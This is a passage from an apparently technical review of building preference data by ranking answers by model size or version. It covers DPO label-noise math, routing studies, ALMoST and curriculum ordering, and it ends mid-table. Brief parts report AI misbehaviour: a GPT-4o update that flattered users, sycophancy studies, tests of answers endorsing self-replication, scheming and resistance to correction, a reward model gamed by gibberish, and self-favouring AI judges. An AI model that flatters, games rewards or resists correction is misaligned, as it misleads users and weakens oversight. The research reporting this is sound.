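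The best-known early complaint concerned GPT-4. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou, of Stanford and Berkeley, compared the versions that OpenAI offered in March and June 2023. Accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to work through a problem step by step when asked. GPT-3.5 improved on the same test over that period. Epoch AI scores the two GPT-4 versions at 126.2 and 121.9, again with overlapping intervals, which suggests that overall performance declined less than the prime-number result would imply. A change in how a model responds can greatly reduce its accuracy on one kind of prompt without much effect on its average performance.

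A general index can also miss a serious regression. In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that flattered users and agreed with them too readily, and withdrew it within days. The company had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and concluded that this had weakened the signals that kept flattery in check. Many users in a trial had preferred the new version. It had also done well on OpenAI's standard tests, but tests of maths or knowledge don't measure how a model treats people.

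Some regressions in 2026 are smaller and more practical. Fronset, a company that compares models for use in software, counted how often a model returned a usable answer on the first call, without a repair or a retry. According to its *A Newer Model Version Can Be Less Reliable on the First Attempt*, the older Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 98.5% of 22,204 attempts and Sonnet 5.5 in 97.8% of 5,793, so the newer model failed almost one and a half times as often. With this many attempts, chance alone is unlikely to explain the gap, but Fronset doesn't tie the rates to particular kinds of work, and Sonnet 5.5 may have received harder requests. Fronset's measure also doesn't cover how good the usable answers were.

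A failed first call is a minor problem for someone collecting training answers, because a program can discard it and try again. Flattery is harder to deal with because a flattering answer is usually complete, well formatted and easy to mistake for a good one.

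## How often the larger model gives the better answer

A benchmark score averages results over many questions, but a size-based label applies to a single pair of answers to one prompt. A model with the higher average can still give the worse answer to a large share of prompts.

The Elo scale, borrowed from chess, converts a difference in ratings into an expected rate of wins. Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two anonymous models, publishes a leaderboard on this kind of scale. It makes the same Bradley–Terry assumption as a reward model, in different units. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the probability that a judge prefers A's answer is

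$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-(R_A - R_B)/400}}$$

For a lead of 100 points, 10^−0.25 is 0.56, so A wins 1/1.56 of comparisons, or about 64%. A wins 76% with a lead of 200 points and 91% with a lead of 400. If the larger model leads by 100 points, labels that always favor it therefore contradict the judge on 36% of pairs.

### What wrong labels do to training

Suppose that a share ε of the labels is wrong and that the errors fall at random. At the start of DPO, a wrong label pushes the student exactly as hard as a correct one, but in the opposite direction. If g is the average push from correct labels, the average over all pairs is

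$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,g + \varepsilon\,(-g) = (1 - 2\varepsilon)\,g$$

The training signal keeps 80% of its strength when 10% of the labels are wrong, 28% when 36% are wrong, and none when 50% are wrong. Geng and colleagues' size-based labels agreed with a GPT-4o judge on 80.5% of pairs, which would leave 61% of the signal if the judge were always right.

More data can make up for a weaker signal. As the fraction of wrong labels, ε, rises, the signal shrinks but the random variation between pairs stays about the same, so the number of pairs needed grows roughly as 1/(1 − 2ε)². Compared with error-free labels, this means 1.6 times as many pairs when 10% of labels are wrong and 13 times as many when 36% are wrong.

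Random errors also limit how far training goes. Let m be the margin by which the student favours the truly better answer, in the units inside σ in the DPO loss. A correct label then pushes with strength σ(−m) and a wrong one pushes back with strength σ(m), so the average push is

$$(1 - \varepsilon)\,\sigma(-m) - \varepsilon\,\sigma(m) = \sigma(-m) - \varepsilon$$

This reaches zero when σ(m) = 1 − ε. With 36% wrong labels, the student stops changing once its implied preference for the better answer is 64%. It still prefers the better answer, but less strongly than it should. The calculation assumes many similar pairs. A student that sees the same few pairs repeatedly can memorise the wrong labels among them.

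Label errors do more harm when they are concentrated on certain prompts. For example, an overall error rate of 20% could consist of 10% on four fifths of the prompts and 60% on the rest, perhaps because the larger model is bad at one kind of task. The factor 1 − 2ε is then 0.8 for most prompts and −0.2 for the remaining fifth, where training teaches the student to prefer the worse answer. Collecting more pairs of the same kind strengthens this preference.

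### Prompts that only the smaller model gets right

The best counts of such errors come from research on routers, which are programs that send each prompt to one of several models, usually to save money by using a small model where it is good enough. To test routers, researchers have every model answer the same prompts, which also shows where the small model is right and the large one is wrong.

If only the larger model is right on a share W of prompts, and only the smaller model is right on a share L, the larger model's lead in accuracy is W − L. Among the prompts that only one model gets right, the share of wrong labels is L/(W + L). A lead of 10 points could come from W = 10% and L = 0, with no wrong labels, or from W = 25% and L = 15%, with 37.5% of those labels wrong.

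*Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (Hossen, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) compared models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters with models of 3 to 4 billion from the same family, using Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3.2. The tests were multiple-choice questions in English, Bangla, Hindi and Urdu. The larger model had the higher average in all nine combinations of family and benchmark, by 8.5 to 32.6 points.

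The lead was smallest for Qwen3 on MMLU-ProX-Lite, a hard test of knowledge and reasoning, where the three larger models answered only 24% to 29% of questions correctly. A hypothetical router that used the larger model only where it helped would have scored 33% to 36%, because it would also have gotten the questions that only the smaller model answered correctly. From these figures, when only one model in a pair was right, it was the smaller one 22% to 37% of the time. Some of those answers were probably lucky guesses, since scores were so low.

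The ranking by size can reverse almost completely when the larger model was trained with a much older recipe. In *When Strong Reasoners Join the Pool*, Chen (2026) gave three models 500 competition maths problems and sampled 30 answers per problem from each. Llama 3.3 70B got 76.2% of its answers right. Two Nvidia reasoning models, with 9 billion and 49 billion parameters, both got 96.1%, although Nvidia derived the 49B model from Llama 3.3 70B.

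| Pair | Problems where the larger did better | Problems where the smaller did better |
|---|---|---|
| 70B and 49B | 20 | 231 |
| 49B and 9B | 46 | 41 |

For the first pair, a label based on model size would pick the worse answer on 92% of the problems where one model did better than the other, and for the second pair it would be little better than chance.

Some routing results show that the smaller model was often good enough, not that it gave the better answer, because the routers look for the cheapest adequate answer. According to *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026), an early router called Hybrid LLM sent 40% of queries to Llama 2 7B instead of 13B with no drop in an automatic quality score. *LLMRank* (2025) reports that a router with perfect hindsight would send 39% of school science questions to Mistral 7B and under 1% to GPT-4.

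When both answers are equally good, DPO with size-based labels still raises the probability of the larger model's answer relative to the smaller model's. The student then learns whatever else distinguishes the larger model's answers, such as their length or layout.

### Luck and lasting differences

Some of the smaller model's wins are luck. Suppose both models have a 50% chance of answering a question correctly. If each answers once, there is a 25% chance that only the smaller one is right, even though neither has an advantage. *What Does a Routing Oracle Measure Under Stochastic Decoding?* (2026), an earlier paper by Chen, makes this argument formally and concludes that one answer per model isn't enough to tell luck from a real difference.

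The distinction matters for training because luck produces random errors, which weaken the signal, while a lasting difference produces errors in the same direction every time. *Are Larger Pretrained Language Models Uniformly Better?* (Zhong, Ghosh and colleagues, 2021) was an early paper to measure the two separately, using BERT, an older kind of language model. BERT-Large did worse than BERT-Base on 4.5% of examples and better on 7%. But two BERT-Base models that differed only in the random seed for fine-tuning disagreed on 8%.

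The team therefore pretrained ten models of each size, fine-tuned each one five times, and compared the averages. BERT-Large was still worse than the much smaller BERT-Mini on at least 1% to 4% of examples, depending on the task, even though its overall accuracy was 2 to 10 points higher. Some of those examples had wrong or disputed labels, but others were labeled correctly.

In *Most of the LLM Routing Gap Is Task Type*, Janghoon Lee (2026) looked for lasting differences between models by running 14 current models twice on 294 questions in Korean, English and Hindi. About 5.4% of the results changed between the runs, even with randomness switched off as far as the service allowed, so Lee counted an answer as correct only if the model got it right both times.

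The best model, Claude Opus 5, got 245 questions right, and 29 of the 49 it missed were answered correctly by at least one other model. Using the same model for every question of a given type, across seven types such as maths, tool use and coding, would have recovered 21 of those 29. Seven of the other eight were coding questions. This is direct evidence of clustering by task type, though Lee chose the model for each type using the same questions that scored it, which inflates the result.

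A larger comparison suggests that task type explains less. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) covers 33 models and 21 datasets, and *Opportunity Is Not Realizability* (2026) lists its main averages. The best single model scored 68.0, choosing the best model for each dataset gave 73.1, and choosing the best model for each question with hindsight gave 91.6. Dataset therefore accounts for about a fifth of the gap between the lowest and highest of these scores, compared with nearly three quarters in Lee's study. With 33 models, at least one is more likely to guess correctly by luck, which enlarges the part of the gap that no grouping of questions can explain.

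Luck is probably not the whole explanation. *The Routing Plateau* (2026) collected ten answers per question from each of nine models, and the hindsight score barely changed when it used the majority result. Yet *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) finds that when frontier models disagree, the prompt gives little indication of which one will be right. So a developer can find the topics where the rule fails badly by checking a sample of size-based labels for each topic, but some repeatable errors will remain scattered through the other topics.

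### Tasks on which larger models do worse

On a few tasks, accuracy falls as models grow, a pattern called inverse scaling. The Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest that McKenzie and colleagues described in *Inverse Scaling* (2023), offered rewards for such tasks and selected 11. One asked models to end a famous saying with an unexpected word, and larger models more often wrote the familiar ending. Google researchers ran the 11 tasks on versions of PaLM with up to 540 billion parameters, and only four still showed inverse scaling. On most of the others, accuracy recovered at the largest size.

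The contest's tasks were designed to make large models fail. Hakim (2026), in *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models*, looked for the same pattern in ordinary benchmarks, testing 31 models from 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems. Models of up to 10 billion parameters did better than models of 70 billion or more on 115 problems, or 7.7%, while the larger models clearly did better on 715. The share of problems on which the smaller models did better ranged from 3.9% on science and technology questions from MMLU to 11.3% on the yes-or-no questions of BoolQ.

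Hakim traces many of these failures to long answers. When told to be brief, four larger models gained 26 points on the 115 problems, while three small models lost 3. The small models' lead fell from 44 points to 15, and the larger models moved ahead on the maths and MMLU problems. Brevity didn't help on BoolQ, where the answer depends on reading a passage.

The count of 115 problems is probably too high, because Hakim picked them for the small models' better results and, unlike Zhong and colleagues, did not correct for chance. But the experiment shows that which of two models does better can depend on the instructions they receive. Kim and colleagues similarly found that a good prompt could outweigh size. A developer can fix this kind of label error by changing the prompt used to collect answers, though a new prompt would not help if the larger model lacked the ability.

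### Truthfulness, sycophancy and size

Developers want more than correct answers to test questions. Early studies of how truthfulness and helpfulness change with model size gave conflicting results. In *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), Askell and colleagues at Anthropic tested models of up to 52 billion parameters. A prompt that showed a helpful, honest and harmless assistant helped larger models more and didn't reduce their other abilities. Models trained on ranked comparisons were much better at telling good answers from bad ones than models trained by imitation, and often gained more from size.

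In the same year, Lin, Hilton and Evans published *TruthfulQA*, a set of 817 questions that many people answer wrongly because of common misconceptions. The largest models were generally the least truthful. The best model gave truthful answers to 58% of questions, compared with 94% for people. Larger base models reproduce their training text more closely, including popular falsehoods. OpenAI reported in 2023 that the GPT-4 base model did only slightly better on the test than GPT-3.5, but much better after training on human feedback.

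Larger models also seemed more sycophantic, meaning more likely to agree with the user. Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that when users first described their views, a 52-billion-parameter model gave answers that matched those views more than 90% of the time on questions about philosophy and language research.

Zhou and colleagues (*Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable*, *Nature*, 2024) found that larger and more heavily post-trained models in the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families gave more correct answers. These models also declined to answer less often, and many of the answers they gave instead were wrong. Even the best models failed some questions that people find easy. If a small model declines to answer and a large one gives a plausible wrong answer, labeling the larger model's answer as better rewards the error.

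Those results describe models that developers have since replaced, and newer work revises some of them. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) measured what happens when a user disputes a model's answer. After the objection, small Qwen and Llama models changed more correct answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to correct ones. This gap shrank steadily with model size and disappeared at 7 to 8 billion parameters, contrary to the preregistered prediction. Both trends could be real, because the earlier work measured agreement with opinions, while this study measured whether models kept correct answers.

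*Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) reports a contrary result. It checked whether each claim was supported in long factual answers from Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. An unsupported claim was 1.28 times as likely after another unsupported claim as after a supported one in the smallest model, and 2.85 times as likely in the largest. The ratio still rose, from 1.08 to 1.71, among answers that contained both kinds of claim, where the model knew at least something about the topic.

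A higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean more false claims. If a small model with a ratio of 1.28 made an unsupported claim 50% of the time after a supported one, it would make one 64% of the time after an unsupported one. A larger model with rates of 20% and 57% would have a higher ratio, 2.85, but would make fewer unsupported claims in both cases. The risk for preference data is that the larger model's bad answers contain runs of errors instead of isolated ones.

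Neither study tested a model larger than 8 billion parameters, so they provide little evidence about today's largest models. Within that range, larger models were better at keeping correct answers when challenged, but their unsupported claims were more likely to come one after another.

### Relative scaling laws

These conflicting trends are easier to compare with a formula for how the gap between two kinds of text or behaviour changes with compute. Held, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Relative Scaling Laws for LLMs*, start from a power law for error, E = αF^(−β), where F is compute. Dividing the law for one test set by the law for a baseline gives

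$$G(F) = \frac{E_{\text{treatment}}(F)}{E_{\text{baseline}}(F)} = \gamma F^{\Delta\beta}, \qquad \Delta\beta = \beta_{\text{baseline}} - \beta_{\text{treatment}}$$

- G is the ratio of the two errors, so 1 means parity.
- γ is the ratio of the two α constants and sets the starting gap.
- Δβ shows where the gap is heading. If the treatment has the higher error, a negative value narrows the gap and a positive value widens it.

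To estimate these values, Held and colleagues trained 255 models, 85 on each of three datasets, with between 10¹⁸ and 10²⁰ FLOP. On one dataset, loss on MMLU's science and technology questions fell from 2.45 to 1.56 over that range, and loss on humanities questions fell from 3.16 to 1.61. The ratio of the second loss to the first dropped from 1.29 to 1.03, so Δβ is about −0.05, and each tenfold increase in compute cut the ratio by roughly a tenth. Among varieties of English, Canadian English caught up slightly with American English, while Nigerian and Sri Lankan English fell further behind.

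The team also used Anthropic's tests of risky behaviour, measuring the probability a model gave to answers that matched each behaviour. Answers endorsing self-improvement, gaining influence or self-replication became more likely as compute increased. The probability of answers endorsing scheming barely changed. For answers endorsing resistance to correction, the probability was flat on one dataset and fell by 0.3 to 0.4 percentage points per tenfold increase in compute on the other two.

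Pretraining at a larger scale therefore does not make a model uniformly safer or more dangerous. A student that learns to prefer the larger model's answers could pick up more of one trait and less of another. But the measured changes are small, and the models tested are tiny by current standards. Even Qwen2.5's half-billion-parameter model was trained with about 500 times as much compute as the largest of them. The models tested were also base models, and post-training can change such answers greatly.

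### What people choose between two answers

Most prompts have no answer key, so the better answer is the one that a person or an AI judge prefers. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (Fradkin, Si and Zervas, 2026) analysed about 115,000 votes from Arena on answers from 105 models. An AI judge scored each answer's accuracy from 0 to 10, and a statistical model then separated the effect of accuracy from the effects of length, formatting and which model wrote the answer. The estimates below are for an average user and prompt, with everything else equal.

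| Comparison | Share of wins |
|---|---|
| Accuracy score of 10 against 7 | 57% |
| Accuracy score of 7 against 3 | 73% |
| Answer one standard deviation longer | 60% |
| Answer with a table against one without | 54% |

People clearly reject bad answers, but a perfect answer has only a modest advantage over a fairly good one. The extra length in the table helps an answer slightly more than raising its accuracy score from 7 to 10. Errors in the accuracy scores may make accuracy look less important than it is. A second AI judge agreed with the first on whether accuracy was low, middle or high for only 81% of answers.

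The study also found that accuracy varies mostly among answers from the same model, with differences between the models' average scores explaining only 9% of the variation. Much of the rest must come from some prompts being harder than others. Because a harder prompt affects both answers in a pair, the 9% understates how well knowing which model wrote each answer predicts which is better. The figure is still consistent with the routing results, where the model that is better on average gives the worse answer on many prompts.

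In simulations based on the votes, 53% of users had a favourite among ten models that was not the best one for the average user. Labelling an answer "better" for everyone leaves out this disagreement, even if the label is correct on average.

### How judges widen the gap

Larger models often write longer answers, so a preference for length can make them look better than they are. On Hakim's 115 problems, the larger models' answers averaged 202 tokens and the small models' 127. In the Arena votes, answers one standard deviation longer gain about 68 Elo points. If a model with answers that much longer leads by 100 points, adjusting for length cuts its lead to 32 points and its expected share of wins from 64% to 55%. Some of the extra length may be useful detail, so the 68 points are closer to an upper limit on the bias than a measurement of it.

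AI judges can be even more sensitive to length. AlpacaEval, a popular test, asks an AI judge to compare a model's answers with those of a fixed reference model. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024), Dubois and colleagues instructed the same GPT-4 model to answer either briefly or at length, and its win rate ranged from 23% to 64%. A statistical correction for length narrowed the range to between 42% and 52%.

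Model judges also favour answers that resemble their own. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji, 2025) found that models matched positive words with their own names and negative words with competitors' names. When the researchers told GPT-4o that it was Gemini, its preference switched to Gemini. Hiding the names from a judge removes this effect, but the judge can still favour a familiar style. The paper cites studies in which models rated their own answers, and those of related models, more highly even after allowing for quality.

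If a judge belongs to the same family as both models in a pair, its favouritism towards that family may largely cancel out. The bias matters more when only the larger model is related to the judge, or when the judge is itself a large model with a similar style to the larger one. High agreement between size-based labels and an AI judge can therefore arise partly because both favour long, neatly formatted answers. Problems with checkable solutions, such as maths and code, are a better test because length and style earn no credit.

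## Ranking a family's answers and ordering them for training

Kim and colleagues used a fixed rule to rank answers from three sizes of one model family, then trained a student model on the ranking. In *Automatic Pair Construction for Contrastive Post-training* (earlier titled *Contrastive Post-training Large Language Models on Data Curriculum*), Xu, Rosset and colleagues (2023) ranked three OpenAI models by version and sorted the pairs of answers so that the student saw the clearest contrasts first. Both methods produced better students, but Kim and colleagues had to filter their pairs to make them usable, and Xu, Rosset and colleagues left it unclear how much the sorting helped.

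### How ALMoST ranks answers

Kim and colleagues wanted to train an assistant, which they called ALMoST, without thousands of human labels and without copying a commercial model. They started with the 7B, 13B and 30B versions of LLaMA, Meta's 2023 family of base models. To make these models respond like assistants, they put a few example conversations in front of each question. They used two sets of examples. The HHH (helpful, harmless, honest) set came from Askell and colleagues at Anthropic. Kim's team wrote the Faithful set by revising HHH conversations to make the answers longer and better formatted.

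Their rule of thumb has three parts: a larger model beats a smaller one, more examples beat fewer, and better examples beat worse ones. It gives this ranking of five configurations:

1. LLaMA 30B with three Faithful examples
2. LLaMA 30B with five HHH examples
3. LLaMA 13B with three HHH examples
4. LLaMA 7B with three HHH examples
5. LLaMA 7B with one HHH example

The team wrote ten questions by hand and had LLaMA 30B produce about 10,000 more like them. All five configurations then answered every question. Five ranked answers can form ten pairs, each with the higher-ranked answer as the chosen one. The questions could therefore have supplied about 100,000 pairs, but the final dataset had 13,687.

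### Why the pairs needed filtering

A model picks its words partly at random, so even the top-ranked configuration sometimes produces a useless answer. When asked which language is most widely spoken in South America, the second-ranked configuration replied that it didn't know offhand and would search the web, while the 7B model answered "Spanish". Kim and colleagues found that such errors made training their reward model unstable.

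Their first filter, a set of simple heuristics, discards answers that contain or begin with phrases such as "I don't know" or "well". It also checks length, because very short answers were often failures. A pair survives if the chosen answer is longer than the rejected one, or if

$$\ell_{\text{chosen}} > M - \frac{S}{2}$$

where ℓ is length in characters, and M and S are the mean and standard deviation of the lengths of the five answers. Suppose the answers run to 900, 400, 30, 200 and 100 characters, in ranked order. The cut-off is about 170, so the filter drops any pair that prefers the 30-character answer to one of the longer answers below it. In one real case, a user asked what the assistant could say about the moon. The 13B model replied "What would you like to know?" and the 7B model gave some facts, so the filter removed the pair.

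The second filter is a small reward model trained on 20,000 pairs from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites where users vote on answers. The team kept a pair only if this model ranked its two answers in the same order as the rule did. ALMoST's labels therefore depend partly on human judgments made for other purposes.

The team then trained a 7B reward model on the remaining pairs and tested how often it matched people's choices in comparisons Anthropic had collected.

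| Source of the reward model's judgments | Agreement with people |
|---|---|
| ALMoST's pairs with both filters | 65.2% |
| Stack Exchange filter removed | 63.3% |
| Heuristic filter removed | 55.5% |
| Stack Exchange pairs only | 63.7% |
| 11,738 of Anthropic's human comparisons | 65.2% |
| 43,835 of Anthropic's human comparisons | 71.8% |
| No training, always pick the longer answer | 59.4% |

With both filters, the rule was about as useful as 12,000 human comparisons on the same kind of question. Without the heuristic filter, it did worse than picking the longer answer, so most of the value came from removing the rule's obvious mistakes.

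Neither filter checks facts directly. On the South America question, the top-ranked answer gave the number of Spanish speakers there as about 537 million, more than the continent's whole population. It passes the heuristic filter because it is long and confidently worded.

### From reward model to assistant

Kim and colleagues generated demonstrations from conversations between two copies of LLaMA 30B. One copy, given the Faithful examples, played the assistant, and the other played the user and asked follow-up questions. At each assistant turn, the model wrote four answers and the reward model picked the best. The team fine-tuned LLaMA 7B on the resulting 19,752 demonstrations. They then ran reinforcement learning on about 20,000 prompts, using the same reward model for the scores and the usual penalty for drift.

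The reward model made a clear difference to the demonstrations. A student fine-tuned on the selected answers beat Alpaca in 54.3% of comparisons judged by GPT-4, and one fine-tuned on unselected answers in 40.0%. With the HHH examples in place of the Faithful ones, and no selection, the figure was 15.0%. (Alpaca is Stanford's version of LLaMA 7B, fine-tuned on 52,000 answers from InstructGPT.)

People compared the final model, ALMoST, with other models on 80 varied questions. They preferred it to Alpaca in 55.0% of comparisons. Against Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on conversations that users had shared from ChatGPT, it won 25%, tied 25% and lost 50%. Reinforcement learning also lowered scores on two other tests. On MMLU, a test of knowledge where guessing gives 25, the score fell from 31.3 for the original LLaMA 7B to 28.9. Accuracy at predicting the last word of a passage fell from 72.1%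 to 65.4%.

### Testing the rule itself

Kim and colleagues also checked whether their ranking was right. GPT-4 compared each configuration's answers with Alpaca's on the 80 questions, once in each order to cancel out its preference for the first answer, for 160 comparisons per configuration. The table shows the wins.

| Model | HHH examples | Faithful examples (three) |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 12 with one, 12 with three, 15 with five | 52 |
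| LLaMA 13B | 17 with three | 59 |
| LLaMA 30B | 39 with five | 77 |

Larger models beat Alpaca more often with both sets of examples, while the number of examples hardly mattered. Switching from HHH to Faithful examples added about 40 wins at every size, more than the 25 added by going from 7B to 30B with the Faithful examples. The 7B model with Faithful examples beat Alpaca 52 times, compared with 39 for the 30B model with HHH examples.

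These results help explain the noise in the pairs. The fourth and fifth configurations won 12 comparisons each, so a label ranking one above the other is probably close to random. The third won only 17. Three of the ten possible pairs for each question are among these three configurations, and the rule does not mark their labels as less certain than the rest.

ALMoST gives the better examples only to the largest model, so its ranking never places a 7B model with Faithful examples below a 30B model with HHH ones, which would have failed badly. This also makes ALMoST's success weak evidence for labelling by size alone. In all four pairs that include the top configuration, the chosen answer had the better prompt, so the reward model may have learned the style of that prompt more than any difference between 7B and 30B.

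### Ranking OpenAI's models by version

Xu and colleagues, at UC San Diego and Microsoft, used models with much larger gaps in quality. They collected answers from InstructGPT, ChatGPT and GPT-4 to 52,000 instructions from the Alpaca dataset. On the AlpacaEval leaderboard, GPT-4 beat InstructGPT in 95.3% of comparisons and ChatGPT in 83.5%, while ChatGPT beat InstructGPT in 89.4%. If the same rates hold on the training prompts, labels that always prefer the newer model's answer are wrong 5% to 17% of the time, depending on which two models are compared. Random errors at those rates would leave 67% to 91% of the training signal.

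The team trained LLaMA 7B with DPO on each kind of pair and compared it with a LLaMA 7B that had imitated ChatGPT's answers.

| Chosen over rejected | Chosen model's win rate | Student's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 over InstructGPT | 95.3% | 59.6% |
| ChatGPT over InstructGPT | 89.4% | 48.6% |
| GPT-4 over ChatGPT | 83.5% | 56.0% |

The student trained on pairs with the widest gap did best, which Xu and colleagues attribute to cleaner labels. But the student trained on pairs with the narrowest gap came second, so the width of the gap can't fully explain the results. Both students learned from pairs in which GPT-4 wrote the chosen answer.

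Imitating GPT-4 did slightly better than any of these, at 61.2%. DPO became more useful once the student had already learned to imitate. For the student that had imitated ChatGPT, one pass of DPO with GPT-4's answers ranked above InstructGPT's reached 70.4%, compared with 65.1% for one pass of imitating GPT-4. Three passes of imitation reached 72.8%, and adding DPO after them raised this to 77.3%. DPO also helped Orca, a 13B Microsoft model already trained on GPT-4's answers. Orca won 50.4% of comparisons with ChatGPT after further imitation and 55.0% after DPO.

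The same pairs worked badly for training a reward model. When Xu and colleagues used one for reinforcement learning, the student won none of its comparisons. Asked for a vegan version of a fried rice recipe, it wrote gibberish, which the reward model scored at 34.6, compared with 22.2 for a sensible answer. The team thinks the reward model had learned superficial differences in wording between GPT-4 and InstructGPT. This is a particular risk when answers are labelled by model version, because every chosen answer comes from one model and every rejected answer from another, so the reward model can get every label right by recognising which model wrote an answer. DPO on these pairs can teach the student the same superficial differences, but the student trained with DPO did not collapse in this experiment.

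### From wide gaps to narrow ones

Training on easy examples before hard ones is called curriculum learning. Xu and colleagues treated a pair as easy if the gap between its two models was wide. Their main schedule started with GPT-4 over InstructGPT and moved gradually to ChatGPT over InstructGPT. At a point t in the run, where t goes from 0 to 1, the chance of drawing each kind was

$$p(\text{easy}) = 1 - t, \qquad p(\text{hard}) = t$$

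Halfway through training, easy and hard pairs were equally common. The reverse schedule began with the hard pairs. Every run used the same number of pairs and started from the student trained to imitate ChatGPT. The team compared the resulting models with two LLaMA models, one trained to imitate ChatGPT and the other GPT-4, on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts and the WizardLM test's 218.

| Schedule | AlpacaEval, v. ChatGPT imitator | WizardLM, v. ChatGPT imitator | AlpacaEval, v. GPT-4 imitator | WizardLM, v. GPT-4 imitator |
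|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy pairs only | 70.4% | 66.2% | 58.7% | 51.9% |
| Easy to hard | 72.5% | 71.3% | 59.8% | 57.4% |
| Hard to easy | 68.8% | 74.1% | 56.8% | 47.4% |

Training from easy to hard pairs beat training on easy pairs alone in all four columns, and beat the reverse order in three. A second schedule kept GPT-4 as the chosen model and switched the rejected model from InstructGPT to ChatGPT. Easy to hard again beat the reverse order in three columns, but it scored 2.8 points lower in the fourth, AlpacaEval.

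Xu and colleagues did not report a run on the same mixture in random order, so their results can't show how much the order added over shuffling. If a shuffled run had scored midway between the two directions of the main schedule, order would have added about 1.5 to 2 points on AlpacaEval. Chance alone moves a win rate by about 1.6 points on 805 prompts and about 3 points on 218, before counting any variation between training runs. The gains are too small and uneven to establish that order matters, though Xu and colleagues call them considerable.

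### Later tests of the order

Li, Geng and colleagues (2025) included the missing control in *Dual-Difficulty Curriculum Learning for Direct Preference Optimization*. They trained Llama 3 8B in stages, from pairs with wide score gaps to pairs with narrow ones, and did a control run with the same stages but with pairs assigned to them at random. The pairs came from UltraFeedback, a public dataset of about 64,000 prompts in which GPT-4 scored answers from many models, and each pair's gap was the difference between its two scores. The table shows results, averaged over five runs, on MT-Bench, which scores conversations out of 10, and Arena-Hard, which reports a win rate on difficult user requests.

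| Training order | MT-Bench | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO, no stages | 8.15 | 35.2% |
| Random pairs in each stage | 8.08 | 34.5% |
| Wide gaps to narrow | 8.28 | 38.5% |
| Simple prompts to complex | 8.12 | 35.9% |
| Both combined | 8.48 | 41.2% |
| Student's progress sets the order | 8.52 | 41.8% |

Sorting by gap added 4 points on Arena-Hard over random stages, with a standard deviation of about 1 point between runs. Also sorting by prompt complexity added another 2.7 points. Li and colleagues measured complexity by sampling ten answers to a prompt and checking how much their perplexity varied under a separate model. The methods finished in a similar order on a second dataset, where people had ranked the answers, and with a 70B student. Three people compared answers to 300 prompts, and they preferred the model trained on the combined order 58.3% of the time and the model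 trained with ordinary DPO 27.0% of the time.

They explain this with the DPO update, which is a direction (towards the chosen answer and away from the rejected one) multiplied by a weight that depends on how well the student already separates the two. They argue that complex prompts make the direction erratic and narrow gaps between the answers make the weight erratic, so it helps to begin with pairs that have simple prompts and wide gaps.

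*Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter* (Pang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) also found that easy-to-hard order beat random order with DPO on UltraFeedback. In about half of that dataset's pairs, the two answers' scores differ by less than one point. In training runs on 5,000 pairs each, pairs with narrower gaps produced worse students. One possible reason is that DPO on two similar answers can lower the probability of both, because the loss can still decrease as long as the rejected answer's probability falls further.

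Pang and colleagues therefore used DPO for most pairs, then trained the student to imitate the chosen answer on the 7,387 pairs with the narrowest gaps. With Llama 3 8B, this raised the length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval from 9.4% to 14.4%, but lowered the Arena-Hard result from 20.4% to 16.6%. The method is also sensitive to how many pairs are used for imitation. When the team used about 30,000 instead, the AlpacaEval figure dropped to 3.8%, well below ordinary DPO.

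The benefit may not extend to all kinds of post-training. For reward models that reason before they score, *mR3* (2025) reports that easy-to-hard order did better on a validation set than random or reversed order. But Mordig, Opedal and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Easy-to-Hard*, found no consistent gain in either imitation or reinforcement learning. They used synthetic arithmetic and logic problems, whose difficulty they set exactly by adding steps or characters. In one case, they trained Llama 3.2 1B on problems of one to five steps and tested it on problems of at least eleven. It solved 28% of them after easy-to-hard training and 27% after random training. The study did not include preference pairs, so it doesn't contradict Li and colleagues, but it is evidence against the general claim that models learn better from easy examples first.

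Later evidence supports a modest gain from sorting preference pairs, but it comes from sorting by a judge's score for each pair, whereas Xu and colleagues sorted by which models wrote the answers. Sorting by model gives every pair from the same two models the same difficulty, even when the weaker model did well, so it is cruder and would probably help less.

### Labels from benchmark scores

Parameter counts and release dates are only stand-ins for quality, and many models have published test results. Jung, Park and Jung (2025), in *ZEBRA*, label pairs using those results. For a model M_i with normalised scores s on m benchmarks, its overall strength is the average:

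$$\text{strength}(M_i) = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{b=1}^{m} s_i^{(b)}$$

Six tests of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following give each model an average score. The answer from the model with the higher average becomes the chosen one, whatever the two answers contain. This avoids some failures of labeling by model size, such as choosing an old 70B model's answer over one from a newer 9B model that scores much higher.

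The team tried three ways of choosing which models to pair. One paired the two strongest models, another paired models with similar patterns of scores, and the third combined both criteria. They applied each method to the answers in UltraFeedback, ignoring GPT-4's scores. Three people checked 150 pairs for each method and agreed with 76.7% to 78.6% of the labels. Agreement was lowest for the pairs from similar models.

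Jung and colleagues then trained Llama and Qwen2.5 students on the new labels and on GPT-4's. Pairing the two strongest models gave an average score of 0.31 over five benchmarks, the same as GPT-4's labels, and the other two methods gave 0.29. This is weaker evidence of equality than it looks, because something in the training or testing held all the scores down and could have hidden real differences between the datasets. The students averaged 0.30 to 0.36 on MMLU, whereas Alibaba reports 0.656 for even the 3B Qwen2.5 base model. In the team's own check of agreement, the difference between the two kinds of label ranged from −0.24 to +0.21 for a single result, which is wide when the average score is 0.31.

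### Rules compared with judges

The table compares the three rule-based recipes with UltraFeedback and Tülu 3, which both rely on a judge.

| Recipe | What decides the label | Estimated cost of labels | Strongest model involved |
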